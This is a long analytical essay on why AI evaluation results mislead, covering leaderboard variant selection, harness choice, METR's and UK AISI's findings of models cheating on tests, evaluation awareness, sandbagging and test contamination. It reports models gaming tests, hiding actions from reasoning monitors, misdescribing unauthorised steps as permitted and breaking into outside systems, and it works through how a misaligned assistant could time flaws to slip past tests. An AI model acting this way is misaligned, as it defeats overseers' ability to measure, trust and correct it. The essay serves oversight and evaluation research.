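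Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. In the Cohere experiment, the company collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. The researchers then fine-tuned three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. On a set of Arena-style prompts, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The 70% copy did slightly worse than the copy trained without Arena data on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Developers with many entries may therefore learn to please Arena's voters without making their models better at much else.

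### Why the best of several equal variants scores higher

Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants. Their scores still differ because different people vote on different questions. If the errors are normally distributed, a single variant has a 7% chance of scoring more than 1.5 standard deviations above its true value, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 50%.

The average of the highest score follows from the same reasoning. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one draw falls below x standard deviations, and φ(x) the normal density. All ten draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)¹⁰, so the expected maximum is

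∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

The best of ten equally good variants would score about 10 points too high on average after 3,000 votes each, and about 17 points too high after 1,000 votes each.

This is much less than the 100 points in the simulation, which drew the variants' true scores and left out voting errors, so the winning variant really was 100 points better than the average. The size of the gain depended on the spread of true scores the researchers chose. A 100-point gain from ten draws implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, but an appendix to the same paper reports a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which implies about 27.

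Real variants differ in quality, and their measured scores also contain random error. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes, the best of ten will score about 32 points above the family's average. About 29 of those points reflect a better model and 3 are luck. A buyer of that exact model is therefore misled by only about 3 points, but a reader who uses the score to judge the developer's other models, or to compare its methods with those of a rival that entered one model, is misled by all 32.

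Luck can also inflate a leaderboard's top score even when no developer hides anything, because the top score is the highest of many. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. They repeatedly ranked all 173 entries on a smaller random sample of the tasks and measured how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on the full set. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high.

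That error is small, but new records often beat the old ones by small margins too. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen entries were close enough to the top score to belong to the leading group.

### The operators' reply and the current rules

Arena objected to the 100-point figure because the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread arbitrarily. It calculated that a developer running 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

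Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion* disagree less about equally good variants than this exchange suggests. The formula above gives about 14 points for the best of 50, and the paper's appendix gives 17.7, using an approximation that overestimates the gain. They disagree mainly about variants that differ in quality. Arena thinks it is good to help developers find their best model. A benchmark should reward a better model, but that doesn't answer the complaint that some developers got many more attempts than others.

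Arena also pointed out that the two identical Cohere models scored 1069 and 1054, with overlapping margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points. Chance could easily produce that gap. But a developer who can publish whichever score is higher benefits from this chance variation, so the overlap doesn't rebut the criticism.

In an earlier reply, the operators stressed that they publish only the score of the model a developer releases. This stops a developer from attaching its best score to a different model, but as Willison pointed out, the developer can still test dozens of models and release the one that scored highest.

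The two sides also disagree about whether access was fair. Arena says that any developer could submit as many variants as it had capacity to test, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. But Arena promised to revise the policy to explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants, so smaller developers may not have known that they could.

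Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, now says so. Under the current rules:

- A developer can test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Arena shares the results with the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw a variant before its test ends.
- If the developer later releases a variant, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it since the release.
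- A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard shortly before public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the score.
- Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it won't stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever it is.

The third rule addresses the confusion over Llama 4. The second reduces the effect of luck, though how much depends on whether the old votes still count. If 3,000 old votes overstate a score by 14 points, adding 2,000 new ones leaves it about 9 points too high. Using only the new votes would remove that error.

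The rules don't require a developer to disclose how many variants it tried. On a page about its codenamed models, Arena says that companies usually test many variations behind closed doors and that it opens the process to everyone. Visitors can vote on the variants, but they don't learn which developer made each one or what it scored, so they can't take the lower-scoring variants into account when interpreting the result a developer announces.

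### One published pass from five attempts

The same problem can affect a safety test. In the running example, a model without the property passes 20% of the time, and a pass on a single attempt barely exceeds the regulator's threshold of 0.8. Suppose the developer can try five times, with independent errors, and publish one pass.

A model without the property fails all five attempts with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the developer gets at least one pass to publish 67% of the time. A model with the property almost always gives it one. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to about 1.5, and the posterior is

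1 / (1 + 0.67) ≈ 0.60

The regulator should now refuse permission. Even two attempts are enough to change its decision:

| Attempts available | Chance of at least one pass without the property | Posterior after one published pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.53 |

The regulator could allow five attempts and still reach 0.8 only if a model without the property passed the test less than 6% of the time.

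Hiding failures does no such harm if readers know that the developer made only one attempt. Suppose the developer would publish a pass but not a fail. Whether or not the model has the property, a published pass is exactly as likely as a pass on the test, so the posterior is still 0.83. If the developer publishes nothing, readers who know that the test took place can infer that the model failed. In both cases, they know as much as they would under full disclosure.

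Readers learn less from a published pass because the developer can replace a fail with another attempt. If they don't know how many attempts the developer made, they also have to estimate that number. Suppose they think one attempt and five attempts are equally likely. After a published pass, their posterior is 0.69, slightly below the midpoint between 0.83 for one attempt and 0.60 for five, because seeing a pass raises the probability that the developer made five.

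Even when a pass is common knowledge, two regulators with the same prior and the same view of the test could reach opposite decisions if they assume different numbers of hidden attempts. A rival trying to predict either regulator's decision would need to know what that regulator assumes.

Attempts are rarely fully independent. If model M passes because of a flaw in the test that it exploits every time, five attempts are no more misleading than one. Variants trained from the same base model fall between that case and full independence, because they make many of the same mistakes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how large a lead must be to count as evidence of a real advantage, given some number of hidden variants. For 27 variants, the required lead is the same as for 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how strongly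 the variants' scores are correlated.

Similar answers can make that correlation look higher than it is. In a family of fine-tuned models that Yang and Chen examined, the correlation between the models' answers, pooled over all questions, was 0.90, but the correlation between their overall scores was only 0.46. The overall score gave equal weight to a benchmark of 1,319 questions and one of 14,042, and the smaller one contributed about 91% of the random error. The models agreed much less on the smaller benchmark, so chance could produce larger differences between their overall scores than the pooled correlation suggested.

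Hidden attempts are often a secondary problem. Yang and Chen checked 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard where one model ranked just above another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had made only one attempt.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

A developer can also choose which result to announce when all of its results are accurate and owe little to luck. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. People can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, released it in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best of the leading models scored about 0.5% at the time. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%.

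On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published two scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context (the material available to it as it works).

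In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the benchmark can measure almost no further improvement. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the Standard score as the one for comparing models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Next Web headlined its report *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

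That headline is overstated, since a harness can't solve anything without a model. The two scores also don't show that a weaker model would reach 99.9% with similar help. To find out how much of the result was due to Astra itself, the foundation would have to test other models with context features designed by those models' developers.

The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other models under the same conditions, so a rival developer trying to judge how far behind it is should start there. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with software that OpenAI built for it. That matters more to a customer who will use the same software, and it supports OpenAI's claim that the benchmark can no longer measure much improvement in Astra with that software.

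With the Standard score, the gap between the two models is 32 points, but it would look like 70 if the 99.9% were compared with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the difference between the models, and no statistical correction for luck would remove that increase.

Which number a developer prefers can also depend on what the test is for. Suppose a benchmark measured a dangerous capability, and a regulator restricted any model that scored above 80%. A developer with these two results would prefer to report the 62.7%. The regulator should use the 99.9%, because a capability that appears only with better software is still available to anyone who has that software. It makes sense to look for the best result when judging what a model can do, as long as the testers confirm that it wasn't a fluke, but the best result doesn't show how reliably a model behaves well.

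OpenAI's choice did less damage than Meta's could have, because the foundation published both figures and named both harnesses. People who read only that Astra had saturated the benchmark may still have assumed that every model was tested under the same conditions.

### Registering tests and reporting every attempt

Clinical trials had a similar problem because a company could run several trials or measure several outcomes and report the most flattering result. Many countries now require researchers to register a trial before it starts and state what it will measure. Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome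 in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

An AI developer could likewise register the exact model, the test, the harness, the number of attempts and the pass threshold, and promise to publish the outcome. But it could secretly run the test first and register only the models that passed. Registration therefore works best when someone else controls the test and counts the attempts. Arena is already in this position because every private variant has to go through its site.

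Reporting every attempt would give readers much more information than reporting a single pass. Suppose the developer in the running example makes five independent attempts and publishes them all. The regulator's probability rises to 0.97 if four attempts pass and one fails, but falls below 0.0001 if one passes and four fail. If the developer published only a single pass, the regulator's probability would be 0.60 in both cases. A developer with a good model can therefore benefit from publishing its failures too.

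Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena ban developers from withdrawing scores, keep every variant's score visible and set a public limit on variants per developer. But Arena's policy has been to publish results only for models the public can use, and developers might test fewer unreleased models there if their scores became public. Arena could compromise by publishing the number of variants tested next to the winner's score. This would reveal little about the other variants and let readers roughly correct for the developer having picked the best of several scores.

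When a developer doesn't disclose how many attempts it made, a leaderboard could publish the curve that Yang and Chen propose, which shows the largest number of hidden attempts at which a lead would still be supported, for each level of correlation. One lead on the Open LLM Leaderboard would no longer be supported if the developer had made three attempts, while another was still supported after every adjustment they displayed. Xu and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish a range of plausible ranks for each model and an estimate of how much luck has inflated its score.

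These remedies deal with the count, but readers also need to know the conditions of the test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for this information, which a developer could include in a system card. Evaluators would use it to justify their methods, state their assumptions and limitations, and fill in six fields about the context. To see how much of this developers and outside evaluators already provide, the researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

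| Field | What the report should include | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system under test, the purpose, and what would make the result obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | The evaluators' access to the model, time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the evaluators got the job and who paid them | 0.15 |
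| Review | Independent checks and a way to submit corrections | 1.10 |

The scores measure how much a report discloses, so a report could get full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed it. Even so, 17 of the 20 reports disclosed nothing about how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and none gave a comprehensive account of the evaluators' access. Scores also varied widely between reports from the same company. Google DeepMind's four reports had averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across all the categories.

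An audit card for Astra would have listed the choice of harness under "what" or "how". The number of attempts would fit under "how", but it has no field of its own, so a developer could fill in all six fields without mentioning it. Staufer and colleagues also reviewed 21 governance frameworks, including laws and company policies, and found that most give little guidance on reporting. A developer that leaves out its failed attempts is therefore unlikely to break any of those rules.

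## GPT-5.6 Sol: when the model games the test

Even a complete record of a developer's attempts can mislead readers if the model got its scores without doing the work. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and the model broke the rules so often that METR's estimates of its ability ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

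Those hours measure how long a task takes people. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's 50% time horizon, isn't the time a model can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

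*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is picking out a file of commands from four file names, and one eight-hour task is making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, though the researchers relied on estimates for 21 tasks.

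The model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each run as a success or a failure. It fits this curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/2.

In the 2025 paper, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, the same curve gives it a 12% chance of completing a 100-hour task.

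The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with maintainers on METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an expert.

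Equal ratios between horizons don't represent equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes, so moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours. The human times are uncertain too. One approach in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this could cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a cut of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

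### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Sol. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. The horizon depends on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
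|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are extrapolated well past the data. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

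The curve flattens out for long tasks, so the horizon is very sensitive to a model's success rate on them. For example, the model with horizons of ten and two hours might be tested only on 16-hour tasks, with its β unchanged. If it honestly completes 45% of them, its horizon is about 13 hours. If it completes another 45% by cheating and the testers count those runs as successes, its success rate doubles, but its horizon grows 16-fold, to about 205 hours.

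Having few long tasks also makes the measure easier for a developer to game. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of the 2025 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for that year's models. Their topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, perhaps unintentionally, by training on those topics.

None of the three treatments is obviously right. If Sol could have done some of the tasks honestly but took a shortcut, counting those runs as failures understates its ability. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, discarding the runs removes failures and overstates its ability. Counting them as successes measures how well Sol can get a good score rather than how well it can do the work. But breaking into a test environment also takes skill, and a regulator worried about hacking might learn more from those runs than from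 the honest ones.

### What readers would have made of one figure

If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, Anthropic might have concluded that it was ahead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

Anyone who saw only the 270-hour figure, nearly seven working weeks, might have concluded that OpenAI was far ahead of everyone else. If horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, the gap between the two figures represents about 18 months of progress. A rival in the race models described earlier would choose very different safety levels depending on which figure it believed.

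If a regulator restricted models with a horizon above 40 hours, or one working week, it would leave Sol unrestricted under the 11.3-hour estimate but restrict it under either of the others. The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate reaches 40 hours, so even a regulator who accepted METR's standard method would have reason to hesitate before leaving Sol unrestricted.

METR made its uncertainty common knowledge by publishing all three figures. Readers could see that a decision with a 40-hour threshold would depend on how METR scored the cheating, and they could expect other readers to see this too. If METR had published one figure without explanation, some readers would have heard about the cheating and corrected for it privately, with no way to know whether others had done the same.

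METR still judged that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is reasonable evidence about a typical new model, but it can't reveal one that has jumped ahead of the trend, which is the case a regulator would most want to catch.

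OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says the informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI approved the post even though it was unflattering, which is some evidence that the informal understanding held.

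METR has since changed its tasks to include much longer ones and more open-ended ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented new evidence from METR's tests and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, Newsroom America reports, models had to design an AI evaluation for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. With human judges, a model has no scoring program to exploit, but the judges are slow and expensive, and a model may still learn to impress them without doing good work.

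### Cheating in UK AISI's cyber tests

Other models also cheat. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, none of which was prompted to cheat. In AISI's cyber tests, a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. It has to hack to find the string, but must stay within the task's limits. AISI counts any step outside those limits as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

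The Decoder gives the share of runs in which each model tried:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so the sampling error is about three percentage points either way if those runs were independent. With similar numbers of runs for the other models, chance could explain the order of the three OpenAI models but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

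AISI calls these rates lower bounds because they come from an AI monitor that read the reasoning and actions in each run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on cheating that people had already found. This test can't cover types of cheating that nobody has noticed. Reducing a monitor's false alarms also tends to make it miss more real cases.

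The rates count attempts to cheat, so they don't show how much any score rose because of cheating. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results it has reported. It can't be certain, because undetected cheating would look like a legitimate success.

Asking the models about their attempts was unreliable. They described the attempts as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes admitted the action but said it was permitted. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant step in 87% of cases, and Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40%. In some runs, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway.

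AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter more. That is mildly encouraging, since it suggests developers can reduce the rate. But a more capable model that cheats just as often could do more damage and be harder to catch. In one misconfigured test that had no solution, a model's attempts to cheat set off a security alert at AISI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, so a model that games a test can also harm people uninvolved in it.

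Cheating also slows down testing. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, partly because several people have to check suspicious-looking runs. Some testers told Axios that they get only days with a model before its release. Testers with that little time have to publish late or check less.

### Evaluation awareness

Cheating in these tests can make a model look more capable than it is. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model look safer on a test of conduct than it really is.

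In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. They had trained OpenAI's o3 to reason from written rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that a user needs. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably in a test. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more aware of the test, and more when they made it less aware. They couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

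Although the experiment doesn't show how large that part was, it shows that a developer can publish an accurate rate of 0.4% without knowing how much the rate would rise in ordinary use.

Developers have continued to report evaluation awareness in 2026. Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, described earlier, found signs of it in about half the samples. OpenAI's November system card, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings are more worrying together because testers detect awareness largely by reading what the model writes. If a model can hide its reasoning, fewer visible signs of awareness would not show that it is less aware of being tested.

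METR makes a similar argument about Sol's cheating. It was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. The same doubt applies to the low reward-hacking rates that Gray Swan reports for some newer models.

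If this argument had no limits, no result could reassure anyone. A low rate is better evidence when testers can show that their monitor would have caught misbehaviour, for example by planting known cases and counting how many it finds. METR also credits OpenAI with not training Sol against its written reasoning. Such training would have created an incentive for the model to hide its intentions there.

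### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also pass a dangerous-capability test by sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that testers who find a model "not capable" are assuming they drew out everything it can do. They think testers can sometimes justify this assumption when the danger is misuse by people. Testers can have more access than a criminal would, including a version without safety training and the ability to train the model further. If they fail with those advantages, a criminal will probably fail too.

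When the danger is that the model itself acts against people's wishes, testers have no such comparison. They need to get close to the model's true limit, and a model that strategically underperforms could prevent that. Barnett and Thiergart couldn't see how anyone would justify the assumption in this case. They want regulators to make developers list and defend their assumptions, and to halt development when the defence is inadequate. On present evidence that would halt a lot of development, though how much would depend on how strictly regulators interpreted "adequate".

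Rivals and regulators can rely more on an observed success than on a failure, because a model that didn't cheat can do at least what it did. In December 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's warning that such results show the models' minimum capabilities and not their upper limits.

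There is little direct evidence that released models sandbag. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and that the review also caught many cases of cheating. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance. By then, METR had improved its monitors to look for this.

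Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra sandbagged its biology tests. On OpenAI's own tests of high-level tasks, the model scored slightly lower than its predecessor. One outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. Two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. A model that underperformed whenever it sensed a test could produce this pattern, but so could refusals or differences between the tests or harnesses, and the scores alone don't make any one explanation more likely. Testers could learn more by training the model further on similar tasks, since a sudden jump in its scores after a little training would suggest that it already had the ability.

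### The regulator's calculation when models recognise the test

In the running example, a model with the safety property passes 95% of the time and a model without it passes 20% of the time. Suppose half the models without the property recognise the test and always pass, by behaving well or by hiding a dangerous capability. The rest still pass 20% of the time, so the overall pass rate without the property is

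0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60

The likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, and the posterior is

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.300) ≈ 0.61

The regulator needs a posterior of at least 0.8, so it should refuse. It would have to refuse even if far fewer models recognised the test, because the posterior drops below 0.8 once about 5% of the models without the property recognise it.

This posterior is almost the same as for a developer who publishes one pass from five attempts, but the remedy for hidden attempts doesn't work here. If no model games the test, a second independent pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 0.83 to 0.96. If half the unsafe models recognise every test, a second pass raises it only from 0.61 to 0.63. Further passes lower it slightly, because a safe model sometimes fails by accident and a model that recognises every test never fails.

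Monitoring the model's reasoning helps, but the monitor has to be very good. Suppose that half the models with the property also recognise the test, without this changing how they behave, and that the regulator counts only passes with no visible sign of recognition. A monitor that catches 60% of the cases of recognition raises the posterior to 0.69. To get back to 0.8, it would have to catch about 95%. For comparison, in 40% of the cases AISI examined, Sol's reasoning contained no sign of its unauthorised actions, so a monitor that read only the reasoning could have caught at most 60% of those cases.

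### Treating a test as a game

The calculation so far gives each model a fixed chance of passing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) argues that testers should instead assume that the model may adapt its behaviour to the test. Its example is an AI coding assistant that a company runs through 1,000 tests and then uses 10,000 times. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and has the goal of inserting security flaws into the code. The company releases it only if no test finds a flaw.

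If a misaligned assistant inserts a flaw 1% of the time, in tests and real use alike, it passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰. After a pass, the odds that the assistant is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real use, it behaves perfectly in every test, and the company learns nothing from a pass.

Now suppose that it plans ahead but can't tell tests from real use. It has to choose one probability p of inserting a flaw, which applies in both. If it cares only about the number of flaws it inserts after release, it maximises

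(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

The misaligned assistant's best choice is p = 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it inserts about ten flaws in real use. After a pass, the probability that the assistant is aligned is 1 / 1.37, or 0.73. The company is therefore less confident after a thousand clean tests than the regulator in the running example is after a single pass.

More tests wouldn't change the 0.73. With 10,000 tests, the misaligned assistant would lower p to about 1/10,001 and still pass 37% of the time, but it would insert only about one flaw after release instead of ten. In this model, extra tests protect people by making a misaligned assistant insert flaws less often, even though they don't make it easier to identify.

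The result holds only if the assistant can never be sure it is in real use. Suppose 1% of real uses contain something that could never appear in a test, such as a reference to an event after testing ended. The assistant can insert flaws only in those cases. It then passes every test, however many the company runs, and still inserts about 100 flaws. Removing such clues or monitoring the assistant in use would help the company more than running more tests.

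Kovařík and colleagues warn readers not to assume that results about these simple models apply to real systems. In particular, real misbehaviour often looks like an honest mistake, so one bad answer doesn't identify a misaligned model as clearly as one flaw does in the simple models.

### Whether current models are that strategic

The assistant in this game pursues a stable goal across thousands of separate conversations, but the evidence that real models do this is weak. When Kovařík and colleagues wrote in 2025, models scored better than chance on tests of situational awareness, but not impressively. In one of their examples, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that this was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly. It wrote this reasoning where its testers could read it, which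 a careful strategist would have avoided.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see, and the models in AISI's study were inconsistent about whether their actions were wrong. In OpenAI's study of real use, described in the first section, models respected warnings more often outside tests than in them, which is the opposite of what the game predicts. But METR observed that Sol often reasoned about the test environment, and the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

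A regulator can't wait for clear proof that a model is gaming its tests, because a model that was good at it would leave little proof. Gaming a test also doesn't require planning. Volkswagen's diesel cars had no goals, but their software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Kovařík and colleagues also describe an experiment with digital organisms, in which researchers measured replication speed in particular test episodes and tried to weed out the fast replicators. The surviving organisms replicated slowly in the test episodes and quickly the rest of the time.

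Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, so training could select for behaviour that appears only during tests. The risk is greatest when the training resembles the evaluation. A regulator could ask what behaviour the developer rewarded and whether the test resembles the training. Both are easier to establish than whether the model planned to game the test.

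## SWE-bench Verified and Claude Mythos Preview: how results go out of date

A result can be correct when a developer publishes it and misleading a few months later. The test questions may leak into training data, so that newer models can pass without the skill being tested. The developer may change the model but keep its name. Or the testers may revise their method and get a different number from the same runs. In each case, the old result stays in circulation, and readers may not know that anything has changed.

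### SWE-bench Verified, from 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can resolve bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects by changing the code. Each project's own programmers have already solved the problems. To succeed, the model's change must pass two sets of automatic tests that the model never sees. One set checks that the change fixes the bug or adds the feature, and the other checks that it hasn't broken anything else.

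Some of these tests rejected correct answers, and some problems were described too vaguely to solve. OpenAI therefore had experts review 1,699 problems, with three experts on each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers soon began to report scores on it routinely when they released models.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

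The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

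OpenAI checked only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500. If all the others are sound, a model with no inside knowledge would be unlikely to score much above 84%, so the best models were already near the top of what the test could measure.

But some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added a parameter of that name and gave roughly the right version. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the top score. Leaks may not explain that rise, because earlier models may have solved some of the same problems in the same way, but a reader who sees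 only the scores can't rule leaks out as the cause.

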